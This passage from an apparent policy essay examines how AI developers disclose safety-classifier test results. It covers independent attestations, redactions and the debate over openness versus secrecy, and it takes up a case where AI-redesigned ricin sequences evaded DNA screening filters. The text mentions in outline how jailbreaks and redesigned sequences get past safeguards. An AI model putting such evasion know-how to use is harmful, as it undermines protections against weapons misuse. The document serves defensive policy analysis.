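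A claim that a classifier stops nearly all weapons requests is meant to reassure, like a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the argument about outside checks applies to it in full. The argument about low hazard does not apply, because the model behind the classifier may well have the dangerous ability, and the test prompts would then be useful to anyone who got past the classifier.

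If developers followed both practices, they would document good results in detail and bad ones in a sentence, which would distort the public record further. The experts are still right about reassuring claims. A developer that wants the public to rely on its classifier should have to show the evidence, and should make a weaker claim if it can't publish it.

### A statement from an outside body

Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing marks if it meets two conditions. It must confirm in the report that it showed those specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party must provide a statement about them (an attestation). McCaslin and colleagues apply this to details such as methods of getting round safeguards, and to any others that a developer reasonably believes should stay private.

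Sample texts show how much a redacted report can still disclose. In one, a test question asks how to enhance a pathogen. The pathogen's name and the steps of the answer are blacked out, but the text still includes the length of the missing material, four steps of about 600 words, and the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile. Readers learn how demanding the test is without learning how to enhance a pathogen.

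The approach would suit two things OpenAI withholds from its Astra card: the full internal safeguards report and three detailed scenarios for biological and chemical attacks, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker.

| Question | Attack scenarios | Internal safeguards report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the card describe what is missing? | Yes, in outline | Only generally, such as information that could help attackers |
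| Has an independent party seen it? | Yes, "select trusted third parties", unnamed | Not stated |
| Does the card print that party's statement about it? | No | No |

For the scenarios, OpenAI cites the Forum's tiers, and sharing them only with trusted outsiders is consistent with the second tier. It would not be enough under STREAM, because readers don't know who the outsiders were or what they concluded. (STREAM is voluntary, so OpenAI broke no rule.)

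The gap matters more for the safeguards report. According to the card, that report informed the recommendation by OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The card names no outside reader of the full report, so the public has the company's summary and no independent confirmation that it is fair.

OpenAI does better with weaknesses in other people's software. One of its tests contained 22 hacking challenges, all but one based on previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI published Astra's score, ten out of 22, but withheld the names of the affected software while it informed the makers through the usual process. This reason for secrecy is specific and ends when that process does. A developer could report its own classifier's failures in the same way, by publishing how many it found, how serious they were and how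 many it had fixed.

An attestation should be specific. Readers learn almost nothing from "Independent experts reviewed our safeguards." A useful statement would resemble this invented one: "We read the full safeguards report for version 3.2 between 4 and 8 May 2026, including the records of 31 successful attacks. The published counts match those records. Three of the attacks still worked when we finished. We did not rerun any tests, and we think the public summary understates the risk from long conversations."

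Even a good statement is only an outside review, and the body may depend on the developer for future access or money. The developer could also ask three bodies for reviews and publish only the most favourable statement. Naming the body before the review begins and giving it the right to publish its own statement would prevent this. Evolv's control over the published report on its weapons scanner shows why that right matters.

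### Would more openness make classifiers safer?

The classic argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how the system works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers have since applied the idea widely. A safeguard that depends on a secret design will fail when someone leaks the design or works it out.

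Attackers can learn a lot about a public chatbot's classifier by sending prompts and seeing which ones it blocks. Ordinary readers won't do that, so secrecy may keep information from them for longer than from attackers. Outsiders also find errors that insiders overlook, such as the contradictory figures in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues.

The comparison with ciphers has a serious weakness because a classifier has no key. The owner of a cipher can publish the whole design and quickly replace a stolen key, but a classifier's design determines which prompts get through. OpenAI also expects that some universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Even temporary secrecy can help with that, especially since nobody can take back weapon instructions once a model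 has given them out.

Defenders of openness can reply that the extra time is worth little if nobody uses it to find and fix weaknesses. A secret design that only its developers test may stay weak for years. But outsiders can test a design without its being published, as OpenAI showed by giving Astra's private testers extra access.

The two sides disagree less than it might seem. The case for secrecy is strong for working attacks and fairly strong for detailed policies. It hardly applies to the four counts, because knowing that a classifier missed 12 of 232 harmful prompts doesn't help an attacker write another that it will miss. The case for openness is strongest for those counts, and Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish an attack that still works.

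### How researchers handled a flaw in DNA screening

Biologists have tried an arrangement between full publication and full secrecy. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen customers' requests for toxins and dangerous pathogens. The software is a safety classifier for genetic sequences, and publishing its weaknesses poses the same problem.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a potent toxin. They produced thousands of versions with different sequences but a similar predicted structure. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the redesigned sequences got through existing filters in tests by two large DNA suppliers. The team worked with designs on a computer, so the tests didn't show that the redesigned toxins would work.

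Horvitz had prepared the finding for a workshop that October. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told him at the workshop that he probably shouldn't distribute the paper. In a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz says the team quietly shared it with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government.

A larger group then spent about two years fixing the problem, using a procedure modelled on how security teams handle newly discovered software flaws. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked his colleagues whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. The group shared its fixes with organisations around the world and published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity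 screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), shows in more detail what the researchers publish and what they withhold. The study tested whether software from four providers could recognise redesigned sequences cut into short fragments.

| Published | Withheld from the public |
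|---|---|
| How the team chose and cut up the sequences | The fragments themselves |
| Test size: 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones | Each tool's verdict on each fragment |
| A performance score for each tool at each fragment length | The names of the tools |
| Which kinds of error the weaker tools made | |

The team calls the withheld data a potential information hazard. Researchers who want it can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva.

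The study by Wittmann and colleagues shows that bad results do not always have to stay secret. They report that one provider's original tool struggled to detect dangerous fragments, that another's raised many false alarms, and that alternative tools from the same two providers performed better. They also published a chart of how detection falls as sequences become less similar to known ones, because they judged that current AI design tools are largely incapable of producing working proteins different enough to escape detection. That judgement could become outdated, but readers can see why they decided to publish.

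The secrecy mainly harms DNA companies choosing software. The study found that the tools differed considerably on short fragments, and it warns that a tool which handles traditional threats well may do worse on highly engineered ones. A company reading the article can't tell which tool to avoid. Anonymity may keep attackers from targeting customers of the weakest tool, but it also spares that tool's maker some embarrassment, and some of the study's authors work for companies that make or use such software. An intermediary could give verified DNA companies the tools' names without publishing them.

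The arrangement also depends on the intermediary, IBBIS. An IBBIS staff member co-wrote the study, so a researcher whose request IBBIS refused might reasonably want someone else to review the decision. IBBIS could help by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses and why.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiers of access to AI tools for biology. The checks on users range from none to requiring a documented project and institutional oversight. Developers can also host a tool on their own servers and let people use it there without giving them a copy.

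The holder of a secret test set could similarly control access by running blind tests like NIST's and returning only the four counts. This would keep the harmful prompts from attackers and the whole test from developers, although a few vetted specialists would still have to read the items to check the labels.

### What the law lets developers redact

California's SB 53 allows large developers to redact the safety documents it requires them to publish. Redactions may protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or be made to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

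The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to omit sensitive commercial information from their public summaries, along with any material that would make their safeguards less effective. The AI Office still receives the full reports, except for redactions that national security law requires.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first decision? | The developer | The developer |
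| Must the public version explain what is missing? | Yes, as far as possible | No specific duty |
| Does an outsider routinely get the full report? | No | Yes, the AI Office |
| Is commercial secrecy a permitted reason? | Yes | Yes |
| Are any error rates exempt from redaction? | No | No |

Combining the two approaches would be better than using either alone. Under SB 53, readers learn that something is missing, and under the EU code, an official can read it. The public may not realise that there is anything to ask about without a description, but one such as "removed for public safety" is hard to challenge unless an outsider can read the missing material.

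SB 53's duty to explain redactions may also be easy to avoid. A developer that writes a short public report from scratch and keeps a longer one for internal use has arguably not redacted anything. Regulators could close this gap by requiring the developer to list the main topics that appear only in the longer report.

In practice, the developer usually decides what to withhold, although it has the most to gain from hiding a failure. It should still propose the redactions, because it knows its system best, and it should give one of the four reasons and a date for reconsidering each one. An outside body that has read the full report should then accept or reject each proposal, and its pay should not depend on its decision.

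A government agency should usually decide what to withhold about nuclear or biological secrets, because its staff may be the only people who can tell whether a detail is dangerous. But an agency that helped build the classifier, as NNSA did with Anthropic's, shares the developer's interest in its success, so a different agency or an independent institute should decide instead. No agency or institute should be able to approve withholding the four counts unless it can explain publicly how an attacker would use them.
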